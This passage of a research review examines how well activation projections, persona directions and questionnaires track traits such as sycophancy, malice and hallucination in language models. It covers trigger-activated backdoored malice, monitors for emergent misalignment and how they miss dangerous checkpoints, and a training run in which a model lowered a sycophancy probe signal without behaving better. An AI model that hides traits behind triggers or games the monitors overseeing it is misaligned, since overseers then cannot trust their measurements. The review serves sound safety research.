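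Duszenko and colleagues found that activation probes were not always more accurate than a baseline classifier that used only the words the model had written. In the Llama model, the probe was 15.2 points more accurate, which suggests that it detected something the wording did not reveal. In Falcon-H1R-7B, the baseline was 8.7 points more accurate. The researchers suspect that Falcon, which combines two kinds of neural network, stores the relevant information in a part that their probes did not read.

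### Untrained classifiers and changing personas

Trained probes can learn accidental features of their training data. For example, a sycophancy probe may learn to recognize the kind of dilemma a prompt describes instead of how the model responds to it. A persona direction needs no labeled examples of the behavior, so it might transfer better to new situations.

Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, tested this in two small Llama models. For deception, they had the models play eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a fact-checker. For sycophancy, they used five sycophantic characters, such as a flatterer, and five non-sycophantic ones, such as a blunt advisor. For each behavior, they subtracted one group's average from the other's to get a direction. They also found the main dimension along which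 the characters differed, which separated the harmful characters from the harmless ones even though it was computed without using those labels.

Mahadik and Skapars then used projections onto these directions to classify responses in five deception datasets and five sycophancy datasets. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen example of the behavior gets a higher projection than a randomly chosen counterexample. Guessing would score 0.5. They describe the results as non-trivial transfer, but performance varied across datasets, and the sycophancy datasets were small, with 106 to 200 examples each. They had also tried several other families of deceptive characters before settling on these, which may have improved the results slightly. The experiment supports the view that persona directions carry some information about behavior in unfamiliar settings, but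 it does not establish that they carry enough for monitoring based on them alone.

Mahadik and Skapars got better results by combining the two approaches. They projected each response onto the three main dimensions of the character space and trained a probe on those three numbers. These probes usually did better than probes trained on full activations when tested on new datasets, but sometimes did worse on the dataset used for training. The projection may discard accidental features along with some useful ones, which would explain both results.

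The sycophancy datasets fell into two groups, and probes transferred well within each group but poorly between them. The deception datasets showed no such division. This fits Vennemeyer and colleagues' finding that sycophancy is several behaviors. Three of the five datasets concern social forms of sycophancy, such as validating a user's feelings or accepting their framing of a problem, and a model could do either often without endorsing a false claim. Researchers who validate a sycophancy direction on one dataset therefore have little reason to assume that it works on another.

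Changing the prompt may also change the trait direction. Researchers usually extract directions from a chat model in its default assistant character, then use them even when the model is playing a different character. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* extracted them again after prompting the model to adopt various personas. The direction for the same trait, such as assertiveness, differed between personas. These differences were consistent across traits and personas and corresponded to differences in how well steering and probes worked.

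If the direction for a trait changes with the persona, a lower projection under a new persona could mean that the model expresses the trait less, or that it expresses the trait along a different direction from the original one. The projection alone cannot distinguish these, and the error is likely to grow as the model moves away from its default character. Users can cause such a move without asking for a persona. In Lu and colleagues' simulated conversations, models stayed close to the assistant character while they helped with code, and drifted away from it when a user was in emotional distress or pressed them about their own nature.

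## Do projections track behavior in base models and after fine-tuning?

Unlike prompting, training changes a model's weights, which changes the activations that a given text produces. A trait direction found in one version of a model may therefore represent something different in the next. Developers who want to reuse a direction across versions need to know how much this matters. Base models are a further difficulty because they have no settled character to measure.

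### Directions in a base model

In a base model, "behavior" means the behavior of whichever character the model is writing. A base model that continues a story about a cruel man is not cruel in any lasting sense. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues had OLMo-3 complete sentences about Alex, the judge rated what Alex did, and the resulting direction represented malice in a character the text described.

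The researchers tested 17 checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training, for four traits: malice, sycophancy, impoliteness and humor. At each checkpoint they built trait directions, steered the same checkpoint with them, and had the judge score steered and unsteered continuations of 20 neutral prompts. Working directions first appeared about 0.22% of the way through pretraining, after roughly 13 billion tokens. They may form earlier, but the method can't detect them until the model writes sentences coherent enough for the judge to score.

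The traits developed at different speeds. Malice had nearly its full steering effect by about 12 billion tokens, while humor had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that this is because malice is common and simple in web text, while humor takes skills the model is still acquiring. As a control, they randomly swapped the "promoting" and "suppressing" labels on the same continuations and recomputed the directions. The real directions had 3 to 10 times the effect of the shuffled ones.

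They also recorded how often each checkpoint showed a trait when the prompt called for it. This rate generally rose during pretraining, but it did not track steering strength. Directions from checkpoints that seldom showed the trait when prompted could steer as strongly as those from later checkpoints.

Directions from early checkpoints also steered the finished chat model, even though the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the direction from the end of pretraining. Later directions worked better. A second model, Apertus-8B, gave similar results, except that malice directions from checkpoints before 13 trillion tokens, which covers most of its training, had almost no effect on the chat version.

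Chat training changed how strongly steering along a trait direction affected behavior. In OLMo-3, the steering effects for malice and sycophancy fell mainly during training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The same projection may therefore correspond to less malice in a chat model than in its base model, in which case a threshold set on one would be wrong for the other.

These steering results don't measure agreement between projections and behavior. They show how altering an activation changes the text, whereas a monitor has to infer behavior from unaltered activations. A direction could induce malice when added but fail to detect it if the model's malice usually arises through a different mechanism. The steering was also strong. For malice, the added vector was half as long as a typical activation. Its effect was uneven, and on continuations about Alex the average score rose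 by 11.2 points with a standard deviation of 26.5.

Some evidence comes from reading activations instead of changing them. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, took the direction that separates misaligned from aligned answers in fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models and looked for it in the base model. A classifier on the base model's activations reached an AUROC of about 0.89, while classifiers trained on shuffled labels did no better than chance. However, the answers that defined the direction came from fine-tuned models, so the result is evidence that the base model can distinguish such answers, not that it tends to write them.

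### Traits that a chat model always or never shows

If these directions exist before chat training, a chat model may still contain directions for traits it never displays. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* looked for them in two open chat models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. Its 53 traits covered four areas: therapy, elementary teaching, work as an autonomous agent, and general style and personality. The researchers called a trait natural if the model averaged at least 70 out of 100 for it without steering and strong steering added no more than 10 points. They called it steerable if it started below 70 and steering raised it by at least 10 points, and intractable if it started low and stayed low or if they could not extract a direction.

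All nine agent traits, such as resourcefulness, were natural in both Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. Sycophancy and hallucination were steerable in both models, and steering raised hallucination in Qwen3-8B by an average of 38.6 points. The models differed most on the 19 general style and personality traits, of which 16 were steerable in Qwen3-8B but only 7 in gpt-oss-20b. Several personality directions that easily steered Qwen3-8B had little effect on gpt-oss-20b.

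How informative a correlation is depends on the trait's category. Judge scores for a natural trait such as resourcefulness hardly vary, so even a good projection would correlate only weakly with them. Sycophancy and hallucination allow a better test because the models show little of either by default and can show much more.

The model gpt-oss-20b refused to write trait-promoting answers whenever the system prompt contained the word "evil". The standard recipe needs to average such answers, so it gave no malice direction to project onto.

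The researchers recovered a direction from AMORAL-GPT-OSS, a public fine-tune of gpt-oss-20b with far weaker safety training. On a scale from 0 to 100, the fine-tune's answers averaged 55.6 for malice under malicious prompts and 3.8 under harmless ones. Adding this direction to the original gpt-oss-20b raised its average score as high as 61.6, with a standard deviation of 44.4, which means most answers scored near one end of the scale or the other. In some of the answers that stayed harmless, the model started reasoning in writing toward harmful content, then returned to its safety rules and refused.

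So a model that refuses to act out a trait may still have a direction for it. But the evidence is limited because the average of 61.6 was the best result over 13 layers and several strengths, the study had no random directions for comparison, and gpt-oss-20b itself served as the judge. Drake and Eberstadt did include random directions, and found a much smaller effect when they transferred a misalignment direction between two Qwen2.5 models that shared only their pretraining. The transferred direction produced misaligned answers 2.8% of the time, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. Both experiments steered the receiving model, and neither tested whether projections onto the transferred direction would reveal malice that arose on its own.

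### Fine-tuning a trait into a model

Fine-tuning offers a more direct test because it can make a chat model malicious without any instruction in the prompt. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 answer ordinary questions about health, careers and car maintenance in the style of an evil, a sycophantic or a hallucinating assistant. They then fine-tuned chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B on these answers. The models showed the trained trait on the other topics too. Models fine-tuned on advice that was merely incorrect showed almost no malice.

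Su and colleagues then examined projections in Qwen2.5-14B models trained on the health questions. The evil fine-tune had moved much further along the malice direction than the incorrect-advice fine-tune, and its judge scores were also higher. This fits the 2025 finding that projections and traits shift together during fine-tuning. But most of the pattern could come from the gap between the two fine-tunes, and the researchers give no correlation for either one alone.

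Su and colleagues also trained models to be malicious only when a question began with a trigger, such as "persona: evil". The training data combined 500 malicious answers to questions with the trigger and 500 normal answers to the same questions without it. Projections and judge scores both stayed near the original model's level without the trigger and rose sharply with it. Larger projections went with higher scores throughout. Su and colleagues call the relation monotonic but report no correlation coefficient.

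This comparison is cleaner than one between two fine-tunes because the weights and questions are the same in both conditions and only the trigger differs. It shows that a projection can detect hidden malice once something activates it. However, a developer who measured the model only on ordinary questions would get a misleadingly reassuring projection and judge score.

The test is still easy, partly because the trigger creates two groups of responses that are far apart on both measures, and a pooled correlation looks best when groups are separated this way. The training answers also came from a prompt asking for an evil assistant, and the standard recipe for the direction uses similar prompts. Good agreement on openly requested malice may not extend to malice that appears by accident. In another comparison, successful attempts to extract harmful instructions had high projections and failed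 attempts had low ones, but the successful attempts used prompts written to suit an evil character and the failed ones used plain requests, so the difference in projection could have come from the prompts alone. Su and colleagues describe their evidence from projections as correlational.

### Separating new text from new weights

Fine-tuning can raise a projection averaged over a model's responses by changing what the model writes or how it processes the same text. Researchers can separate these two effects by running the trained model's responses through the original model.

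Let p₀(x) be the projection when the original model reads text x, and p₁(x) the projection when the trained model reads it, with the trait direction held fixed. The original model wrote x₀ and the trained model wrote x₁. Then:

total change = p₁(x₁) − p₀(x₀)

text part = p₀(x₁) − p₀(x₀)

weight part = p₁(x₁) − p₀(x₁)

The two parts add up to the total change. Suppose the original model's projection is 2 on its own responses and 5 on the trained model's responses, and the trained model's projection is 7 on its own responses. The total change is 5, of which 3 comes from the text and 2 from the weights. The split depends somewhat on whether the text or the weights are changed first. If the trained model's projection is 3 on the original model's responses, then changing the weights first attributes 1 to the weights and 4 to the text. A careful study would report both splits.

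Measuring the text part requires no access to the trained weights. Developers run the original model on the new responses, much as they would give them to a judge, so a projection that changes only through the text is another assessment of the same text. The weight part can contain information that the text does not, and developers can measure it before the model has written anything. It can also change for reasons unrelated to the trait. Su and colleagues compared each model's activations on its own responses, so the shifts they measured combine the two parts in unknown proportions.

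### What the weights alone reveal

In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) gave every checkpoint the same 115 neutral prompts and read the activation at the last prompt token, so any change in the average projection had to come from the weights, not the text. They compared these changes with the share of misaligned answers each checkpoint gave to separate questions, as rated by GPT-4o. They called a checkpoint dangerous if that share exceeded 6%.

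The test covered four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, fine-tuned on three datasets that the researchers had not used to calibrate their monitors. Of 468 checkpoints, 217 were dangerous. One monitor used the change along a single malice direction. Others used changes along seven directions: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. For comparison, another monitor used only the size of the total change in the average activation.

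| Input to the monitor | Type of model | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malice direction | linear | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| Seven trait directions | linear | 16.6% | 21.1% | 0.936 |
| Seven trait directions | nonlinear | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| Size of total change | nonlinear | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |

The malice direction did well at catching dangerous checkpoints, but it also flagged a quarter of the safe ones. Seven directions together did much better, but only with a nonlinear model. With a linear one, their AUROC was about the same as that of the malice direction alone. The size of the total change, shown in the last row, carries no information about any trait, yet by AUROC it ranked checkpoints slightly better than the malice direction. Part of what a projection measures after fine-tuning may therefore be how far training has moved the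 model.

Nghiem and colleagues tested this with a fourth dataset, about extreme sports. They fine-tuned each model once on dangerous advice and once on harmless answers to the same questions. The harmless answers produced almost no misalignment, but they shifted activations across the seven directions 72% as much as the dangerous advice did in Llama and 65% as much in Qwen. The nonlinear monitor still missed only 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints and falsely flagged 0.9% of safe ones, so the pattern across traits held information that the size of the shift did not.

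The monitors gave little advance warning. In 24 dangerous runs on the first three datasets, the seven-direction monitor raised its first alarm before the model crossed the 6% line in four cases, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterward in four. Each model needed its own calibration. A monitor calibrated on the smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and recalibrating it on that model reduced the misses to 16.4%. Monitors calibrated on well-behaved models also failed when the starting model was already misaligned, and recalibration did not fully solve this.

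Drake and Eberstadt found that the training method can change which way a projection moves. They fine-tuned the chat version of Qwen2.5-32B on code with hidden security flaws, a standard way to produce emergent misalignment. They trained all the weights in some runs and used LoRA in others. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, and a setting called the rank controls how many. They then measured the cosine between a misalignment direction and the overall change in activations on a fixed set of inputs.

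| Training method | Misaligned answers | Cosine with misalignment direction |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 10.4% | +0.17 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 5.1% | +0.11 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 1.3% | +0.05 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.3% | −0.10 |

The rows are in the same order on both measures, which is good agreement for four fine-tunes on identical data, but two details make it less impressive. First, the direction came from LoRA fine-tunes that had become misaligned, so positive values for LoRA are partly built in. Second, full fine-tuning moved the model away from the direction with both insecure and secure code (the average cosine over four runs was −0.073 and −0.065, respectively), so its negative value doesn't show that insecure code made the model kinder.

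Steering along the direction during training can have the opposite of the intended effect. When Drake and Eberstadt steered a model away from misalignment while training all its weights on bad medical advice, the finished model gave misaligned answers about 50% of the time, up from 24%. Training may have adjusted the weights to compensate for the steering, and that adjustment would remain after the steering stopped. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that this happened in a 7-billion-parameter model under particular conditions. Removing the direction from a finished 32-billion-parameter model reduced misaligned answers from 21.4% to 9.8%, as expected.

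Fine-tuned base models show a similar general drift. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) measured how far activations shifted on 50 neutral prompts in 24 fine-tunes of Qwen3-8B-Base, each trained toward a different trait. All 276 pairs of fine-tunes had shifted in somewhat similar directions, and a component common to all of them made up about half the length of each shift. After the researchers removed this component, traits that were opposites in behavior, such as caring about humans and acquiring resources, were no more opposed in activation space than random pairs.

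These are comparisons between fine-tunes, not projections onto trait directions built from contrasting prompts, so they do not test the usual method directly. But they give reason to doubt that training a model away from a trait will lower its projection as much as training toward the trait would raise it. They also suggest comparing each fine-tune with one trained the same way on harmless data, as well as with the original model.

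### Training against a sycophancy judge

All the fine-tuned models so far learned by imitating example answers. In reinforcement learning, a model generates its own answers, and training makes the ones that earn a high reward more likely. If the reward depends on a judge, the model may learn to write text that the judge scores as low in sycophancy without changing in other ways. A small student project for a Stanford course tested what happens to the projection when a model is trained with such a reward.

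The student trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 two-choice science questions. In every prompt, the user claimed to be fairly sure of the wrong answer. One version of the training rewarded only correct answers. A second version also subtracted a penalty based on a judge's rating of how far the response deferred to the user's belief. The student then compared each trained model with the original on 200 new questions, using the judge's ratings and a response-averaged projection onto a sycophancy direction.

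Training for correctness alone lowered the average judge score by 3.0 points and barely changed the projection. With the penalty, the judge score fell by 4.4 points and the projection rose by 0.29. A second run with a different random seed showed the same pattern, as the judge score fell by 7.5 points and the projection rose by 0.22. The rises in projection are statistically significant but small, roughly a tenth of the standard deviation across prompts.

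To find the source of the rise, the student ran the responses from the first penalized run through the original model. The change in text contributed +0.32 and the change in weights −0.03, so the rise came almost entirely from what the trained model wrote, not from a sycophantic internal state behind honest text. The judge and the projection therefore gave opposite results for the same text.

The model's answers support the judge's finding that the model gave in to users slightly less often, though the evidence is thin. Each question had two options and the user always favored the wrong one, so the model could answer correctly only by disagreeing with the user. Accuracy rose by 5 and 8 percentage points in the two penalized runs, compared with 3.5 points in the run without a penalty. The difference between 3.5 and 5 points is only three questions out of 200. The drop in judge scores also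 came mainly from responses in the middle of the scale, while the most deferential responses largely remained, so the penalty seems to have removed mild concessions more than complete ones.

The projection was probably measuring something other than deference on facts, so it may not have been wrong either. The student built the direction from open-ended questions of opinion, with prompts that asked the model to please, praise and validate the user, whereas the judge was instructed to score deference on a question of fact. Under earlier instructions, which covered flattery and validation, the judge had scored these short answers close to zero. The answers contained hardly any flattery, and Vennemeyer and colleagues found that flattery and agreement with false claims have nearly unrelated directions. The projection was a poor guide to deference on this task, although steering with the same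 direction had raised general sycophancy scores from 4 to 90.

The study covers only one model, one trait and two penalized runs, so it cannot show how common such disagreements are. The evidence that the projection did not fall is stronger than the evidence that it rose slightly, because the rise might not appear with another direction or another set of questions.

In one further run, the student added a penalty to the reward for high projections onto the sycophancy direction. The projection fell by 2.76, more than one standard deviation, but the model's treatment of mistaken users did not clearly improve. The judge score showed no significant change, and accuracy rose by only half a point. The reward had no limit on how much the model could gain by lowering its projection, and training concentrated on that. This time 27% of the change came from the weights, meaning that the trained model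 had a lower projection than the original even on identical text.

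## Do questionnaire scores predict what chat models do?

A questionnaire takes the least work of the three measurements because it needs only a few dozen one-number answers. A fair test compares its accuracy with how well questionnaires predict human behavior. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, cite human studies in which the correlation between a broad trait and one specific behavior rarely exceeds 0.20. A person's stated intention to do a particular thing predicts behavior better, with an average correlation of about 0.47.

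### Big Five scores and psychological tasks

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave Big Five and self-regulation questionnaires to 12 chat models, from small Qwen and Llama models up to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They then gave the models tasks adapted from psychology. To measure risk-taking, they described a game with 32 face-down cards and asked how many the model would turn over. Most cards might earn points, but a bad one would lose points and end the game. To measure stereotyping, they had the model sort words such as "peace" and "hostile" under the names of two social groups. To measure honesty, they had it answer a factual question and rate its confidence in the answer twice, to see whether it was overconfident and whether its ratings were consistent.

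In the sycophancy task, the model answered yes or no to a moral dilemma, then saw the same dilemma again with a user who favored the opposite answer. Its score was how often it switched. All of these scores are calculated directly from the model's choices, so no judge's opinion affects them. However, none of the tasks measures malice, and the closest measure they have to hallucination is overconfidence.

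For most pairs of a trait and a task, research on people suggests which way the relation should go. Agreeable people, for example, tend to conform more. Among the models, only about 24% of the relations were statistically significant, and 52% of those went in the human direction, where chance would give 50%. Agreeableness matched the human direction most often, in 62% of all cases, and neuroticism least often, in 45%. But higher agreeableness went with significantly less sycophancy among the six smaller models and significantly more among the six larger ones.

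Larger models matched the human pattern somewhat more often, but only Qwen3-235B, at 82%, was clearly above chance. With twelve models tested, one such result could easily be due to luck.

This test may understate how well questionnaire scores predict behavior. Each model answered under 27 settings, which combined three system prompts, three temperatures (the temperature controls how random a model's word choices are) and three repeated runs. The questionnaire and the tasks ran in separate conversations that shared only these settings. Much of the variation in one model's trait scores across such settings is probably noise, which can't predict how the model behaves in the tasks.

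A second experiment avoids this problem by changing the traits on purpose. Han and colleagues told the models, in three different phrasings, to play a character who was, for example, agreeable, supportive and compassionate. They then used logistic regression to estimate how the odds that a model was playing the character changed as its scores rose. In one comparison, the coefficient for self-reported agreeableness was 3.95, so a score one standard deviation higher multiplied the odds by about 52. The coefficient for sycophancy was 0.03, which multiplies the odds by 1.03. Similarly, when the character was disciplined and goal-oriented, self-reported self-regulation changed clearly, but there was no reliable change in risk-taking.

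These coefficients aren't correlations, and the two regressions used different numbers of predictors, but the gap is far too large for these differences to explain. A better objection is that an agreeable character doesn't have to abandon a moral opinion because a user disagrees. Questionnaire scores were also easy to shift, since a model that has just been told it is compassionate only has to repeat this when answering an item about kindness.

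### Questionnaires and replies to ordinary questions

Card games are unlike most of what people use chat models for. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) used 104 questions that people had asked chatbots, advice columns or online forums, with five prewritten replies to each. In earlier work, 681 people had rated how close each reply was to their own thinking. A reply counted as agreeable if agreeable people tended to identify with it, and likewise for the other traits.

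The researchers calculated the log probability of each reply under eight open chat models and averaged these values by trait. For each model, this ranked the Big Five traits by how likely the model was to write each trait's replies. They compared this ranking with the rankings from two Big Five questionnaires, one with 44 items and one with 10.

| Rankings compared | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
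| 44-item and 10-item questionnaires | 0.77 |
| 44-item questionnaire and reply probabilities | 0.26 |
| 10-item questionnaire and reply probabilities | 0.11 |

Correlations between unrelated rankings of only five traits vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, so the results for individual models, which ranged from −0.50 to 0.90 with the longer questionnaire, mean little. But the difference between 0.77 and the two lower figures is statistically significant, and the researchers found a similar gap for ten personal values, such as benevolence and power. Two questionnaires about values correlated at 0.74 with each other but at only about 0.3 with reply probabilities.

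People's questionnaire scores did predict which replies they identified with, so the replies themselves don't seem to be the problem. The main limitation is that the probability of a prewritten reply is only a stand-in for behavior, since a model might give all five replies a low probability and write something else. Song and colleagues checked this by having each model write ten replies of its own to each question. The most probable prewritten reply typically ranked fourth among the fifteen, so the prewritten replies were at least plausible.

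The two questionnaires agree so well with each other partly because their items make it obvious what they measure. When the researchers asked models which trait an item was about, the models scored 0.83 out of 1 on the 44-item questionnaire and 0.09 on the everyday questions and replies. A model that recognizes items about agreeableness can answer them all consistently, whatever it would do in a real conversation.

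To test this, the researchers reworded the items to make the traits less obvious. "Is talkative", for example, became a description of someone who keeps a conversation going when others have nothing left to say. The share of variation in a model's answers explained by the item's trait fell from 49% to 24%. On average, the answers agreed better with the reply probabilities, which suggests that the obvious wording had hidden any connection between the two.

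Chat training seems to strengthen the habit. In four pairs of base and chat models, the value that an item targeted explained 42% of the variation in the base models' answers and 61% in the chat models'. With disguised wording, the figure was about 45% for both. The Big Five showed no consistent pattern of this kind, but Han and colleagues found that chat models' Big Five scores varied less from run to run than base models' scores. Steadier answers after chat training are therefore weak evidence that a model's character has become more stable.

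### Self-reports and advice

Many questionnaire items describe things that a chat model never does, such as going to parties. A model's answers might predict its behavior better if the items and the behavior were about the same thing. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) matched the two with a method called STAR. They reworded items about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness from human questionnaires as statements about giving advice. An item about putting oneself in another person's shoes when upset became a statement that the model recommends doing so.

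The researchers produced 2,262 short dilemmas from 155 such statements. In each dilemma, a user has to choose between an action that fits the statement and one that goes against it. Three people checked every dilemma, and another ten chose the action they preferred. The researchers put the dilemmas to 25 models, 20 times each, and required a definite recommendation. A judge model only had to identify which action a reply recommended, and it was right in all 100 cases the researchers checked by hand.

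They compared the advice with the models' own ratings of the statements. They used only dilemmas on which people were divided, because a sensible model may set aside its usual tendency when one action is clearly better. All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. This mismatch is less serious than it seems, because the middle of the rating scale need not correspond to recommending the impulsive action in half of these dilemmas.

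The mismatch in rankings is harder to explain away. Models that described themselves as more empathetic than others often didn't give more empathetic advice. Within a single model, stronger agreement with a statement also didn't reliably predict advice that followed it, and for some traits the relation was negative. Taubenfeld and colleagues chart these patterns but give no correlation coefficients, so it is hard to say exactly how weak the relation is. Inconsistent advice doesn't explain the weak relation, because repeated answers from the same model agreed more than 90% of the time on average, even on dilemmas that split people evenly.

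### A questionnaire written for language models

Perhaps the trouble is that empathy and the Big Five are human traits, and language models differ from one another in other ways. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* tests this possibility with 300 new items about things chat models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers that nobody asked for. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers to the 240 agree-or-disagree items fell into five groups:

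- responsiveness: adapting to the user and engaging with the request
- deference: keeping to the request and withholding judgment
- guardedness: caution, including refusing ambiguous requests
- boldness: original and opinionated answers
- verbosity: adding disclaimers, introductions and offers of more help

To measure behavior, the researcher collected 2,500 responses to 20 everyday prompts. Three judge models rated all of them, and none rated a model from its own developer. A panel of 151 people rated 300 of the responses. The table shows correlations across the 25 models.

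| Trait | Self-report and people | Self-report and judge models | People and judge models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

Ratings by people and judge models largely showed the same differences between models, but the models' self-reports mostly did not. Noise in the human ratings only partly explains this, because a perfect questionnaire would still have reached an agreement of 0.55 to 0.78 with them, depending on the trait. Guardedness is the clearest example because people rated it most reliably. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as much less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

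Verbosity is a partial exception. Its correlation of 0.40 is fairly high given how noisy the ratings were, but with only 25 models it could be due to chance. Self-reported verbosity hardly predicted how many words a model wrote (0.12), so if it measures anything, it is the impression that a model adds more than the user wanted.

The questionnaire also had 60 items in which the model read a description of a situation and chose among four responses. These items covered the same topics as the agree-or-disagree items, but the average correlation between the models' rankings on the two kinds was only −0.07. If describing a situation is enough to change how models compare, it is not surprising that the comparison also changes in real conversations.

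### How a model judge can flatter a questionnaire

On responsiveness, the self-reports agreed much more closely with the judge models (0.53) than with people (0.18). A researcher using only judge models would have concluded that this part of the questionnaire worked well.

This could happen because models share an ideal of a good assistant, and the responsiveness items describe much of it. A model that has learned this ideal thoroughly may rate itself as responsive and write in a style that other models rate as responsive, even if human readers don't find it more responsive. Both scores would then rise together because of something that human readers don't notice or don't value.

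The usual precautions would not reveal this. Researchers often use several judges and check that they agree, but judges that share a bias also agree. Researchers also correct for judges' preference for long or heavily formatted answers. Here the correlation between self-reports and judges' ratings rose to 0.67 after such a correction.

The evidence for this effect is thin, however. The difference between 0.53 and 0.18 is barely statistically significant (p = 0.04), even before correcting for testing five traits. Noise could also account for a good part of it. People rated far fewer responses than the judges did, and their responsiveness ratings had a reliability of 0.47. If people and judges were rating the same quality and the judges' ratings contained no noise, the formula for noisy measurements would reduce a correlation of 0.53 with the judges to about 0.36 with people, which is half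 of the drop to 0.18. The judges also showed no general tendency to make self-reports look accurate, since their ratings had an average correlation with self-reports of only 0.13 over the five traits.

Still, the risk matters for any study that relies on a model judge alone, as most research on projections does. It does not affect the negative results described so far in the same way, because Han and colleagues used no judge, and the judge in STAR only had to recognize which action a reply recommended.

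### Asking about a specific behavior

Kocielnik and colleagues, several of whom also worked on *The Personality Illusion*, offer the best defense of questionnaires. They argue that earlier studies made the test too hard in two ways. Those studies measured the Big Five, which are meant to describe people across all kinds of situations and so are poor predictors of any single behavior. They also gave the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations, so a model could not carry a stated intention over into its choices.

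Their alternative comes from the theory of planned behavior in psychology. In this theory, people act on intentions, which are shaped by their attitude to the action, the social pressure they feel and their sense of control. Their questions therefore name the behavior and the situation. For example, they ask whether the model intends to be careful when it turns over cards in this game, rather than whether it is cautious.

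The researchers tested 11 chat models on four tasks similar to those in the earlier study. In the first experiment, each model answered the questions and then did the task in the same conversation, without being told to be consistent. On the three tasks that a model could deliberately control (the card game, honesty and sycophancy), the correlation between self-reports and behavior averaged about 0.40, close to the human figure for intentions. Big Five scores still predicted almost nothing, and even the best trait for each task had a correlation of only 0.06 or 0.07. Of 88 combinations of model, task and trait, three gave a statistically significant correlation, about as many as chance would produce, and only one of the three had the expected sign.

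Specific questions predict behavior much better than broad ones when the model can still see its answers. Models vary widely around the average, from 0.75 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which tended to do the opposite of what it had said.

Each correlation describes a single model and comes from 54 observations: 27 combinations of settings, each with two versions of the questions that described opposite policies. For sycophancy, one version described relying on independent judgment and the other described deferring when uncertain. The researchers adjusted the sign of the behavioral score to match the policy. A high correlation may therefore mean mainly that a model follows whichever of the two policies it endorses more. This is a real form of agreement, but it is more like a pooled correlation than a within-condition one. The researchers report that their main findings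 hold when they analyze the contrast between the versions directly, except that honesty could not be checked cleanly because its two policies were not true opposites.

A developer choosing between models needs a questionnaire that ranks them correctly. Kocielnik and colleagues state that differences in self-reports between models go along with differences in behavior. The two studies that each compared 25 models found little sign of this. STAR's result is particularly hard to reconcile with the claim that broad traits explain the weak agreement, because its statements and dilemmas were closely matched.

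### How questions influence the behavior that follows

When a model answers questions about sycophancy and then faces a user who disagrees with it, the questions and answers are still part of the text it is continuing. If the model answered that it intended to rely on independent judgment, that exchange acts as a mild instruction to do so. If it then keeps its position, its self-report and behavior agree, but possibly only because the questions influenced the behavior, an effect psychologists call priming.

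To test this, Kocielnik and colleagues moved the task to a new conversation and kept the settings the same. They also calculated how stable the self-reports and the behavior were by correlating each with itself across the two arrangements.

| Task | Self-report and behavior, same conversation | Self-report and behavior, separate conversations | Stability of self-report | Stability of behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
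| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

The last two columns show why the agreement disappeared for sycophancy. The models described themselves similarly in both arrangements, but their behavior in one was unrelated to their behavior in the other. If the questions had merely revealed a fixed tendency to defer, removing them would not have changed the behavior. In three models, the stability of behavior was between −0.89 and −0.96, so removing the questions reversed the pattern almost completely.

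Self-reported honesty predicted behavior much better, with a correlation of 0.53 in separate conversations. This is the best evidence in this research that a self-report can predict behavior without influencing it. Training may have shaped both how a model describes its confidence and how it rates its confidence in an answer. The two are also unusually similar, since the honesty task asks the model to rate its own certainty. It is too early to expect the same result for hallucination in long answers, where a model has to avoid inventing things rather than say how sure it is.

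The result also depends on the model. Across all tasks, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation in separate conversations (about 0.65 each). Qwen3-235B, the only model that beat chance in the earlier Big Five study, fell from 0.72 to −0.14.

Users don't start conversations with a questionnaire about sycophancy, so predictions of ordinary use should rely on the figures from separate conversations. A developer who tested for sycophancy right after asking about it could see a model resist pressure that would sway it in a new conversation.

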